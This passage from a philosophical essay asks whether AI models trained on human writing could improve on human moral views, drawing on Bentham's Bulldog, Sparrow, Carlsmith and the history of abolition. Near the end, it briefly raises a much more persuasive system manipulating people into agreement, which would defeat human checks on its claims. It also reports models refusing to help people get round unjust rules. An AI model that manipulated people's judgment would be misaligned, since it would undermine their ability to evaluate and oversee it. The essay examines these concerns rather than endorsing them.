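Bentham's Bulldog's other reply to the worry about consciousness is that models will have absorbed such intuitions from human writing. Current models' answers already reflect the view that pointless, intense pain is bad, and future models might be able to match the judgments of reflective people. The first part of this reply seems correct. A model needs no faculty of its own for the broad intuitions that nearly everyone has, because people have written them down many times.

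But a model absorbs the exceptions to a moral intuition along with the intuition. Londoners inherited the intuition that pain is bad together with the habit of ignoring the pain of a carter's horse. A model trained on their writing would probably learn both, much as today's models seem to have learned to object more readily to harming dogs than pigs. Relying only on thoughtful, well-educated people, as Ross recommends, would not have solved the problem either, since many of them in 1907 favoured sterilising people in institutions.

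So the reply shows that models can have the materials for moral insight, but not that they can tell good intuitions from bad ones. People have the same difficulty. A child in Philadelphia in 1700 learned both the Golden Rule and the custom of owning slaves from the adults around her, and she had no inner signal of which to doubt. William Burling says he recognised the evil of slavery before he was twelve, so some children did doubt the right one, but most did not, even as adults.

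Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which may well be true of clarity and rigour. But an intuition that every grader shares would not look like a flaw in anybody's reasoning, so each generation of systems could pass it to the next. Excellent reasoners might also reach different conclusions, as Bentham's Bulldog admits, with the ideal Kantian no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian.

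### Having something at stake

A moral problem belongs to a particular person, an idea that Sparrow (2021) develops from the philosopher Raimond Gaita's work in *Why machines cannot be moral*. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well.

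Most people will feel that something has gone wrong in Adam's case, but nobody feels this about Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage. Sparrow argues that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, whereas Adam's decision is essentially his own and he will have to live with it. Sparrow adds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it, so the most valuable advice for Adam would come from someone who had faced a similar choice.

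This seems right about advice. When Cugoano accused the British public of sharing in the guilt of slavery, his life gave the accusation a weight it would not have had from a young man who had just won a Latin prize. But a claim can be true even if its author lacks the authority to give it force, as the doubts about Equiano's birthplace show. If he was born in South Carolina, he lacked the authority that readers gave him as a witness to the Atlantic crossing, but what he wrote about the crossing was no less accurate. Sparrow allows that some moral advice, such as a new way of framing a problem or an explanation of a theory, is as good from one source as from another. The circularity objection is about whether a model can produce advice of this sort that improves on what people already think, so saying that the advice would leave people unmoved does not defend the objection.

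Having a stake can also distort judgment. Elizabeth Anderson's account of how power biases people is largely about how slaveholders' interests distorted their reasoning. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that machines could have an advantage here, since developers might make them more resistant to self-deception than people are. The advantage would disappear if developers passed on their own interests, such as a company's interest in models that don't upset its customers.

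A stake in a wrong may be most useful because it gives people a reason to raise a question that no one has asked. Slaves had considered whether slavery was lawful before Peter Peckard set the question as an essay topic. A chatbot mostly answers what it is asked, and its training gives it no grievance that would lead it to bring up something else. People with no stake in a wrong also usually need someone else to prompt them before they think about it. Users can partly make up for a model's lack of a stake by asking it which accepted practices are hardest to defend, though the answers would need checking.

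### Extending moral ideas in a human way

The arguments so far concern whether a model has the means to find a better view, and they assume that there is one to find. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, raises a different problem. He observes that much of philosophy consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn words such as "honest" or "cruel" from a limited range of examples, then have to decide how they apply elsewhere. He gives the example of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that question.

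If there isn't, people may still care a good deal about how the extension goes. They would want it done by methods they would endorse, even if those methods are complicated, poorly understood and peculiar to human beings. Carlsmith therefore speaks of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy, though he leaves open that human methods might also be the right ones. But if those methods are partly accidents of human psychology, teaching ethics to a machine would resemble raising it in a culture more than teaching it physics.

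At first this seems to help the disanalogy reply. Woolman and the slaveholders he visited had the same kind of minds, so when he showed them what their principles implied, there was a good chance they would see it too. A machine with other habits of thought might draw a conclusion from the same principles that no human would accept, and there would be no neutral standard by which that conclusion was an improvement.

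On reflection, Carlsmith's view does more damage to the circularity objection, which holds that learning from human opinion prevents a model from improving on it. If good moral reasoning means reasoning in human ways, then learning from humans is the obvious way to acquire it, and a model that had learned only from chess games or proofs would be worse placed. Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror, and on this view the human material it reflects would be the right material to learn from. Bentham's Bulldog makes a related point that if moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, it should be easier for machines to discover, because it is then a factual question about people.

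Carlsmith himself expects very capable systems to know how people would extend their concepts. He worries more about whether they would be disposed to reason that way when it matters. Lazar's group found the same gap between recognising a reason and acting on it when models refused to help people get round unjust rules.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on human-likeness. First, people extend moral ideas in different ways, as Carlsmith acknowledges when he asks whose version of philosophy a machine should follow. Bentham and Lewis Gompertz both cared about animal suffering, but only Gompertz concluded that people should stop eating meat. Second, human-like reasoning can lead to bad conclusions. Holmes reasoned in a human-like way when he extended the case for compulsory vaccination to compulsory sterilisation, and eight members of the Supreme Court accepted it. A method that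 produced both abolition and eugenics can't be what distinguishes them, unless something in it, such as further reflection or better information, eventually favours one over the other.

The other concerns checking. If an improvement is whatever people would endorse after reflection, the natural test of a model's moral claim is whether they do endorse it. Manipulation, Carlsmith's main example of a concept that machines need to extend correctly, could defeat this test. A system much more persuasive than a human might get people to agree with almost anything, and their agreement would then be poor evidence. The people Woolman visited could at least take their time, ask their neighbours and tell him he was wrong.

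### The premise that divides the two sides

A defender of the disanalogy reply can grant that models follow the Golden Rule argument and understand what Cugoano wrote. The defender's argument starts from the fact that accepted principles support more than one conclusion. They could have led a Quaker of 1700 to free his slaves or to decide that Africans were an exception. Anyone who improves on a culture has to sense which contradiction matters and which belief to give up. Human beings have feelings that don't come from anyone's opinion, such as their own pain and, sometimes, distress at a stranger's, and these feelings occasionally lead a person to reject what everyone else believes. Whatever a model has in place of these feelings came from the culture's own writing, so when nearly all the writers share an error, the model has nothing independent to check it against.

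The best counterargument is that people who suffered, or who pitied those who did, left a record of what they felt, what they risked to end the suffering, and which arguments eventually persuaded them. Most of the reformers were not victims of the wrongs they opposed, so they also depended on such evidence, and Clarkson got most of his from books. Their feelings were also a poor guide when nothing else corrected them. The same people who pitied a barefoot man in the snow felt that slavery was normal. A system that can learn from testimony, compare it with the excuses made for those wrongs, and identify who stood to gain from each account does much of what the reformers did.

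The two sides therefore disagree about whether enough of what the reformers' feelings contributed is in the written record to correct the opinions recorded alongside it. By 1785, the written record on slavery probably contained enough. The disanalogy reply is stronger for a wrong whose victims have left no words and whose critics, if there are any, haven't yet published. A person might still be troubled by seeing such a wrong, but a model would have to be told about it.
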